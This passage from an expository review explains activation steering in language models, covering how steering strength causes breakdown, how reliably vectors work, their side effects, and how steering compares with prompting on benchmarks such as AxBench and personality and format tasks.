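A vector's effect depends on its length as well as its coefficient. Turner and colleagues multiplied the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector by 10 at layer 20, where it was already about as long as a normal activation. They estimate that around 90% of the activation came from the vector after rescaling, yet the text stayed fluent. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences.

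Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain what goes wrong. They start with a simplified model in which the steered vector determines the next token directly, with no layers in between. Let p(z) be the probability of token z without steering. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after texts with the attribute, minus the average after texts without it. Their definitions imply that steering with a difference-of-means vector makes the probability of z proportional to

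p(z) × exp(αM(z)),

where α is the steering coefficient. Suppose there are only three possible next words, "fine", "glad" and "joy", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| α | "fine" | "glad" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As α increases, a word gains probability only while its M is higher than the average M of the words the model would currently write. "Glad" therefore rises at first, but falls once "joy" has pulled the average above 1, the M of "glad". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words rise and then fall like this, while those with the highest M keep rising. M does not depend on the prompt, so at a large α the same word is the most likely next word after any text, including right after itself, and the model repeats it.

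A real transformer behaves similarly. The rescaling that lets a long steering vector outweigh the rest of an activation also limits how much each later layer can add, however large α is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the limit of large α, the output depends only on v, not on the prompt. In their experiments on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, a few tokens dominated at α = 200. When steering toward joy, these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In some cases the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop.

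Larger models can break down too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. At a strength of 3, one reply began with four repeated markers instead of an answer.

Steering makes a model worse at predicting text even before its own output breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this by cross-entropy, which rises as prediction gets worse. In their theory, the increase is proportional to α² when the steering coefficient α is small, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0 in every model. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. But some of the increase is the intended effect, since a model steered towards evil should be worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

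One way to choose a coefficient is to find the value at which the text breaks down, then search below it for the coefficient that gives the most of the attribute while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit. The best value varies from prompt to prompt.

### How often steering works

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on two older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. For each question, they tried seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line through the results and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means raising the coefficient by one adds 2 to the logit difference. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

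The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets they were negative for nearly half the questions. The average slope can still be positive in such a set. For example, it is 0.65 if the slope is 2 on 55% of questions and −1 on the rest. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "B", others when it was "A" or "Yes", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training data.

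Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Most vectors that worked kept working when the prompt included added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. They transferred less well when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. It could still be a problem, because people often steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

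In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 similar sets of questions and again Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This fits the sentiment results of Du and colleagues, where the differences from individual pairs pointed well away from the shared direction.

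Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested many more models, up to 36, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test contrastive activation addition. Two of their three methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is the activation from a prompt with five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals. It replaces the activation in a run without examples. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, which the researchers add to the activation in such a run. They measured how much of the five-example accuracy each vector recovered on 11 tasks.

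| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The percentages are shares of all combinations of model and task. Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half the accuracy achieved with five examples. Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between models. Tan and colleagues had found that steerability depended mostly on the behaviour, but they compared only two models and used a different method, so the results do not really conflict. In the newer tests by Ye and colleagues, success also differed between models. With the best source text in the table above, it was 59% in Gemma, 51% in Qwen and 34% in Llama.

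### Side effects and attempts to reduce them

Mild steering can leave a model's other abilities almost intact. Turner and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL on 29,774 fill-in sentences, such as one about salad spinners removing water. Adding the wedding vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions. The vector also improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of others. But the coefficient was only 1, and sentences like the salad spinner one have little to do with weddings.

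Stronger steering does more harm to the quality of a model's text and to its general performance. When Turner and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B continue negative film reviews, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%. It also raised the text's unnaturalness score, as measured by another model, from 6.1 to 15.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Stickland and others in which strong steering sometimes harmed performance about as much as halving the computing power used for pretraining. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites other work that found a similar trade-off. It also cites a finding that, under stricter evaluation, contrastive activation addition was less effective than reported.

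Several newer methods try to avoid this damage by replacing the fixed coefficient. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. With a coefficient of λ = 3, an activation with a projection of −1 moves to 2, and one already at 4 moves to 7. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore steers less when an activation already points in the desired direction. To prevent damage, it also turns steering off for prompts that differ too much from the examples used to build the vector.

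*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a fixed coefficient with two other steering rules on Qwen3.6-27B. As the coefficient rose, the fixed rule moved activations steadily further from their targets, to a distance of about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion, and the text became less coherent. Under the other rules, the distance reached only about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. Some of the damage from steering seems to come from pushing activations further than necessary, but adjusting the strength alone would not fix a vector that has the wrong effect on nearly half of its inputs.

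### What successful steering shows about the model

Turner and colleagues take the success of activation addition as evidence that models represent attributes as directions and use those directions. They add that steering establishes causality only in the contexts they examined. Steering shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the same direction without steering.

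Braun made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but had similar effects, so they cannot all be the one direction that the model uses.

The vectors from different recipes could still all overlap with the direction the model uses. Suppose that direction is u = (1, 0, 0), and two recipes give (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine between these two vectors is only 0.36, but with a coefficient of 5, each raises the projection onto u by 3. Steering would succeed with both, even though each vector's larger component is orthogonal to u. Turner and colleagues saw something similar when they kept only the first 1,120 of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers and set the rest to zero. For one prompt, this produced more wedding words than the full vector did.

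A vector can also work by making particular words more likely, without changing how the model processes the text. In the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, the prompt no longer matters and the joy vector only makes words like "happiness" and "laughter" likely. In their main tests, another model counted any joy-related word as joy, even in nonsensical text, so a high score does not show that the steered model has started to treat anything as joyful. The preference experiment on Claude is harder to explain this way, because the vectors changed which of two activities the model chose.

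Tan and colleagues also raise a problem with the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so a vector that works near the examples used to make it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. If the stronger claim is true, and the same direction represents the attribute in every context, a vector should keep working when the prompt changes. The vectors that kept working in their tests are better evidence for a shared direction than any success on the original questions. The vectors that failed are harder to interpret, because the model may not represent those behaviours linearly, or the method used to build the vectors may have found the wrong direction.

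## What a prompt does to the same activations

An instruction in the prompt changes the same activations that a steering vector does, but doesn't require building a vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured that change token by token and tested how closely steering could reproduce it.

### The change an instruction makes

They had a model answer questions with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and then ran it over the same answer with and without that instruction. At each answer token, they subtracted the activation without the instruction from the activation with it to get Δ, the instruction's effect. The answer has to be the same in both runs, because otherwise Δ would also include the effect of different text. But then the model processes a sycophantic answer even in the run without the instruction. Its activations there probably lean towards sycophancy already, and Δ holds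 only what the instruction adds to that.

This Δ is the total change built up by a given layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also isolated each layer's own contribution. They gave the layer the prompted activations from the layer below, but replaced the activations at the instruction's tokens with unsteered ones so that the layer could not draw on the instruction.

Δ would be an ordinary steering vector only if it lay along a single direction and had the same size at every token, but its size varies. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others' hardly at all, and Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same unevenness with other traits and models. The largest changes came at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the answer could still become more or less flattering. For example, if a user complains that holidays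 have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees, a lot depends on how the reply begins, but little is left to decide halfway through the word "wholeheartedly".

The changes were also uneven across layers. Some layers contributed almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the layer researchers had picked for single-layer steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. A single vector thus seems to work best at about the depth where an instruction has made most of its changes.

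### A steering rule that imitates an instruction

To allow for the unevenness, Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the fixed coefficient with one computed from each activation:

h + λc(h)v, where c(h) = max(0, h·w − t).

Training sets the directions v and w and the threshold t of a prompt steering replacement model. With t = 1, the model adds 2λv to an activation h for which h·w is 3, and nothing to one for which h·w is 0.5. It assumes that a token's own activation determines how strongly the instruction would affect it. This is plausible because an answer token gets information about the instruction only through attention, and the attention weight depends partly on that token's activation.

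One version steers a single layer and another steers every layer, with a separate v, w and t for each layer. To train both versions, Heyman and Vandeputte kept the prompted answers that a judge model rated as coherent and as showing the trait. They fitted the parameters so that the steered activations on those answers matched the prompted ones as closely as possible. In an alternative method, they fitted the parameters only to make the prompted answers more likely, without matching activations.

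Their test of faithfulness used new questions. If D is the total change that steering has made by some layer, its distance from the prompt's effect is

‖Δ − D‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where the bars stand for length. A perfect copy scores 0 and no steering at all scores 1. For comparison, they measured how far apart the activations were under differently worded instructions for the same trait.

From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the all-layer replacement came closer to the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic than equivalent instructions did. Other traits and models showed similar trends. The comparison favoured the replacement, which was trained to minimise exactly this distance, while nobody had tuned the equivalent instructions to resemble each other. The distance between equivalent instructions is still a useful yardstick, because even instructions that people would treat as interchangeable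 leave the model in measurably different states. A steered state that differs from a prompted one by a similar amount is therefore meaningfully close.

A fixed vector added in a single layer did worse than no steering at that layer, with a distance above 1. One reason is probably that the instruction changes activations by different amounts at different tokens. Where it changes the activation by only 0.2, a vector of length 1 in the same direction misses by 0.8, four times the instruction's change. The distance fell below 1 in later layers, so the model partly corrected the mismatch. Fixed vectors in every layer came fairly close to the prompted activations after the same kind of training, presumably because later layers redistribute what the vectors add.

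The two all-layer methods produced similar activations, even though their vectors pointed in quite different directions. So a vector can reproduce a prompt's overall effect without resembling what the prompt does in the same layer.

The first assumption, that a single direction is enough, also fails for some instructions. For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations. The model often followed these instructions better when the replacement was trained for the output alone. The replacement could then produce the right behaviour without copying the prompt's internal effect. Heyman and Vandeputte summarise the method as covering single instructions, not full system prompts.

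In principle, someone could exactly reproduce the states that a simple instruction produces by recording Δ at every token and adding it back. These experiments show that a much simpler steering rule can bring a model close to those states. They don't show that a prompt can imitate steering, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained their vectors to land near prompted states, and most steering vectors have no such constraint.

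### Rewriting text as an edit

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when changing an existing token can have the same effect on attention as adding a new one. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values that it draws from earlier tokens. Suppose one existing token has weight 1 and value 0, and the others have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 4 makes the output

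(4 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (4 + 1 + 3) = 2.

Without the prompt token, the output is also 2 if the existing token's weight rises to 4 and its value rises to 3, because (4 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 8 = 2. One steering vector can make both changes if part of it can change the token's attention weight without changing its value.

This match is exact for one head at one position, with everything else held fixed. A later token that attends differently may need a different edit, and the error grows as its attention differs more from the original. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

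Text can also take the form of a change to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward part of a layer. Call it s without some earlier context and s + δ with it. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W, and

W(s + δ) = (W + U)s, where U = (Wδ)sᵀ / (s·s).

The layer therefore computes the same result if we delete the context and add U to the weights. U is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to only one direction in its input. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged, s = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then U turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and adding this to Ws gives (1, 1), which equals s + δ. But for another token with s = (0, 1), the same U does nothing, even though the context may have affected that token too, so each token needs its own update.

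In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries δ around the feed-forward part, which requires a second correction, a vector that Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector. They checked the full formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context differed from those with the altered weights by only about 10⁻⁶. They also fitted a single fixed update to many queries. In a one-layer model, this update approximated the effect of the context on new queries, and the approximation improved as they used more queries.

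*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and any layer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to architectures like those of Llama and Gemma, but it too gives no single update that replaces the context for every query.

The algebra is correct, but it can't explain how a trained model uses its prompt. One can rewrite any change to a nonzero vector as a change to the matrix that multiplies it, and Dherin and colleagues note that their formula holds even for an untrained network. The formula does agree with Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements that the effect of a text varies from token to token and that a fixed edit can only approximate it.

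### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues compare how prompting and steering affect behaviour. They use Bayes' rule, by which the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are its prior odds times a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Here the hypothesis is that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for it, and steering changes its prior odds.

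The researchers tested this on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a statement is something the model would say. Each set targets one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. They also added a contrastive activation addition vector at one layer, varied its strength, and recorded the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

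With N examples and a steering strength of m, their formula for the log-odds of that answer is

am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting value, and a is how much one unit of steering adds. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If α were 0, every example would count equally, but with α between 0 and 1, later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues chose this form because earlier studies found that models' predictions improve with context length according to a power law.

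The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activation, adding a fixed vector changes them by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for a simplified model similarly implies that the log-odds between any two words change in proportion to the steering coefficient.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this produces a sudden switch. If a = 4, b = −12, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 4m − 12 + 2√N.

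| Examples | Log-odds, m = 0 | Probability, m = 0 | Log-odds, m = 1 | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.00 | −8 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −8 | 0.00 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 49 | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 8 | 1.00 |

Without steering, the first 16 examples add 8 to the log-odds, yet the probability reaches only 2%. Going from 25 to 49 examples adds just 4, but takes the probability from 12% to 88%. Steering adds 4 in every row. With no examples the effect is invisible, and with 25 it changes the model's usual answer. The number of examples at which the probability passes 50% is

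N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)),

which here is 36 without steering and 16 with it.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average across the five personas. For each persona, the researchers fitted the formula's four constants to 725 averages, each taken over 100 random sequences of examples.

The fit is very good, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fitting, and the personas and numbers of examples were the same. The many settings in which the answer was almost certain also raise the correlation. For the harder task of predicting where the switch occurs, the correlation was 0.97. The formula also did well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, on traits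 that the model already tended to endorse.

Another test used sentiment labels for financial news instead of personas. The examples in the prompt had the three labels switched around, and the model had to learn the new meanings. The formula's predictions of how often it did so had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results.

The rule fails when steering is too strong. Above a strength of about 3 for the first three personas, or 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones, the probability moved towards 50%, even with very long prompts. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also note that the rule describes averages better than individual prompts. Tan and colleagues had found that a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on many single questions, which a fit to averages would not reveal.

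*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the same rule to whole responses when studying how to shape what a model learns in training. It treats the effects of prompting and steering as approximately additive, but only in the range where both change the output predictably.

### The same answer from different states

In the table, 16 examples with steering and 36 without both give log-odds of 0. Under the rule, the two cases are equivalent for the next answer, but their activations need not match. Even the rule's derivation requires them to agree only on one projection.

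A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that examples do more than move the activation along the steering vector. They rebuilt the psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained examples. Its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped sharply after the first example, and the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original at the same vector length. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness also changed how strongly a model's activations indicated anger, a side effect that a formula with one concept and its opposite cannot represent.

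Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the state that examples produce. They gave models ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the task no longer made sense. Adding a function vector to the shuffled version can restore the right answer. If the vector works by recreating the state from the correct version, copying that state into the shuffled version should also restore the answer.

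They made each edit at the last token of the prompt, in a layer where steering worked well. The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong one's, as a share of the increase from the first row's edit.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation in this layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copy it in this layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
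| Add the function vector | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect, and the natural activation itself had almost none either. So the vectors can't work in that layer by putting the model into the state that the examples produce there. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length as the effective one worked at least as well, including one for a different task.

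The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues picked settings where steering worked. They also compared activations only in the layer they edited. Later layers might bring the steered state closer to the prompted one, as partly happened in Heyman and Vandeputte's work.

Some edits seem to change a state that the model then uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a small puzzle and write down its state after every move. They then altered part of that state in the activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% of the time in another. Adding a function vector also produced the intended next state in about 64% of cases, but most of what it added lay outside the part of the activation that the successful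 edit had changed.

### What happens when new evidence arrives

Two states that give the same answer now may respond differently to what comes next. One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, an ideal observer who initially considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely would put the chance at 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare steering with prompting.

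In one experiment, researchers showed models records of coin tosses and took the difference between the mean activations for records with 75% heads and those for records with 25%. Adding this vector once, at the last few tokens of a record, changed the model's prediction of the next toss about as much as a real change in the record would. The researchers then added 16 new tosses to the prompt. At most 12% of the steered change remained in Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B. When the difference came from the records themselves instead of steering, 42% and 43% remained, respectively. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the steered change, so the new tosses must have erased it.

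Li and colleagues suggest that these models reread the text for each prediction instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. Steering changes a belief without adding any text to reread. But a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept 40% of the change when the researchers steered 16 positions, compared with 29% for real records. Most of its layers carry forward a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, which may be why the change lasted. Because they tested only one such model, the researchers could not tell whether this or another difference was the cause.

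When the vector stayed on while the model read the new tosses, it added a constant to the log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires. Their account of steering as a change in prior odds therefore fits continuous steering better than it fits a single edit.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the model act as if it had seen more evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses resisted new evidence about as much as 17 new tosses would. They added the difference between the activations for 64-toss and 8-toss records to those for a short record, but its resistance stayed at the equivalent of 3 to 5 tosses. Copying in the last activations from a long record didn't raise it either. A long record's resistance thus seems to come from the many tokens the model can reread rather than from the few activations at the end.

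Even when two answers both come from text prompts, matching answers are weak evidence that the model is in the same state. The researchers compared full records of 64 tosses with one-sentence summaries of the same counts, choosing cases where the model gave the same estimate for both. After identical new evidence, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other in five of six models.

A brief edit can still have a lasting effect if the model generates the text that follows. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last token of a prompt, or a few tokens starting there, often changed the whole answer. In one case they steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusal at the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model wrote "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. They could not tell whether a hidden state or the generated words carried the effect. The coin results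 in the two 8-billion-parameter models make the words a plausible explanation, because later tokens can attend to "Sorry" just as they would to a prompt.

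## Steering and prompting compared on the same tasks

A company that wants its model to write cheerfully needs to know whether an instruction or a steering vector works better, and what else each changes in the text, even if it doesn't care which internal states produce the cheerfulness.

### Making the comparison fair

Both methods should aim at the same attribute, and a judge, usually another language model, should rate how strongly each answer shows it. The answers also need a coherence rating, because stronger steering often increases the attribute but makes the text worse. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B towards three personality traits with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. At a strength where the steered answers averaged 80 out of 100 for coherence, they scored 74.8 for the traits, slightly above the 71.6 for prompting. But the prompted answers were more coherent, and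 at a steering strength that matched their coherence, the steered answers scored only 34.8 for the traits.

Researchers also have to tune the steering strength, preferably on different questions from those in the final test. This tuning gives steering a small advantage. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, chose among 20 strengths for each concept, while the prompt had no such setting. Researchers could tune a prompt's wording instead, but the studies below mostly tried one wording or a handful.

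### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, the benchmark that later work most often uses for this comparison. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 at two layers each, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers built steering vectors from these and 72 ordinary responses. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

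Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to everyday requests that had nothing to do with it. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and scored the best one on five others. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (c), for relevance to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and so does gibberish about bridges. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5.

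On the layer-20 concepts, prompting scored 0.731 with the smaller model and 1.075 with the larger one, while difference of means scored 0.178 and 0.322. The scale goes up to 2, and prompting's scores were low partly because the judge was strict about fluency. The smaller model also often answered the request well but left the concept out. In Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown, its prompted answers averaged 1.76 for relevance, 1.07 for fluency and only 0.72 for the concept.

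AxBench also tested how well each direction detects its concept in text and found that, as with sentiment, accurate detection did not guarantee successful steering. Difference of means and a linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but their steering scores averaged 0.239 and 0.098 across the four layers. ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and produce the concept at the same time, detected concepts about as well (0.938) but steered far better, with an average score of 0.543.

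The benchmark is less informative about attributes such as sentiment. Its concepts are automatically generated labels for features found in Gemma by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract properties.

A method can also score well despite some loss of output quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several steering methods on 50 AxBench concepts, requiring minimum ratings for relevance and fluency. A minimum of 1.0 changed the scores little, but above 1.2 they dropped sharply, most for the methods with the strongest steering effects. By 1.7, no concept met the minimum for every method.

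### How trained vectors caught up

Later methods closed the gap by training the vector instead of just subtracting averages. RePS trains it on pairs of responses in which one is preferable to the other. HyperSteer trains a second network that reads the user's request and a description of the concept, then computes an edit for that request. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement models imitate the effect of an instruction, with a strength that varies from token to token. These are the layer-20 scores:

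| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Fixed vectors in every layer, trained to match prompted activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Replacement model in every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The replacement model beat prompting by 19% on the smaller model and 4% on the larger one, entirely because of its higher concept rating. On the smaller model, its answers mentioned the concept more (a concept rating of 1.06, compared with 0.72 for prompting) but answered the request less well (a relevance rating of 1.43, compared with 1.76). Both differences were smaller on the larger model.

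The trained methods also had the advantage of 72 example responses per concept, written by a more capable model than the one they steered, while the prompt contained only a short instruction and no examples. AxBench is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two as people normally use them, but it does not test the best prompt.

### Personality at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte's personality test controls for quality more directly. They steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or inclined to make things up, and generated ten answers to each of 20 questions per trait. For each steering method, they searched for the strength at which its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows the average trait scores at that point.

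| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer replacement model and prompting are practically tied on the two Llama models, and steering is clearly ahead only on Qwen. Much of the improvement over the simple vector comes from steering every layer, since fixed vectors in every layer did about as well as the replacement model on two of the three language models.

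Steering can outperform the instruction it imitates because the vectors were trained only on outputs where the instruction worked. An instruction that works 70% of the time can still produce enough good examples to train a more reliable vector.

### Instructions with details

Prompting has a clearer advantage for format instructions, such as answering in JSON, avoiding commas or writing a set number of sections. Heyman and Vandeputte tested these on four models, fixing the steering strength at 1 instead of tuning it, and used a script to check whether each answer complied. The table gives the percentage that did, for the version of the all-layer replacement model trained only on the output. The last two columns leave out five kinds of instruction that require a detail such as a number or an exact closing phrase.

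| Model | Prompting | Steering | Both | Prompting, no details | Steering, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 82.0 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

The instruction to write three sections shows why the details matter. The researchers trained one set of vectors for all instructions about sections, whether they asked for two, three or five. If the right change to an activation is s + n, where s stands for "divide the answer into sections" and n depends on the number, then the single vector that best fits all the examples is s plus the average of the n's. That vector is the same whatever number the user wants. The steering test also left the instruction out of the prompt, so the model had no information about the number.

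Someone could train a separate vector for each number, or try to make the steering strength represent the number. But a request for three sections with two bullet points each also requires the model to track which number goes with which item. This is the binding problem again. Adding a "three" vector and a "two" vector at every token would not specify the pairing, whereas a prompt states it in words that later tokens can attend to.

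When the two methods are combined, the instruction supplies the details and the vector makes compliance more likely. The combination raised compliance more than prompting alone on all four models, but it usually made the answers less coherent. On Gemma-2-9B, the version in the table gained 1.9 points of compliance and lost almost 15 points of coherence. A single-layer version raised compliance on that model from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

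### From enthusiasm to the word "hooray"

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the target was. A broad sentiment target might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray". They used eight targets at each level, with 70 training pairs and 30 test questions for each. Their overall score is again a harmonic mean of ratings for the target, relevance and fluency, but on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the sentiment scores, averaged over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

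| Method | Broad | Narrower | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| RePS | 2.92 | 2.57 | 1.18 |
| Instruction | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.39 | 3.33 | 2.93 |

Prompting outperformed steering at every level, but the gap was small for broad targets and very large for exact words. A likely reason is that a fixed vector acts at every token, so one strong enough to make "hooray" likely once tends to make it likely everywhere. With an instruction, the model can include the word somewhere without changing the rest of the answer.

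For broad targets in both personality and style, such as sounding autonomous or being more wordy, steering with difference of means had a slight advantage over a plain instruction on all three models. But when three examples were added to the prompt, it beat the vector in four of those six cases and matched it in another. Comparing steering only with a plain instruction can therefore make it look better than it would against a prompt that took slightly more work.

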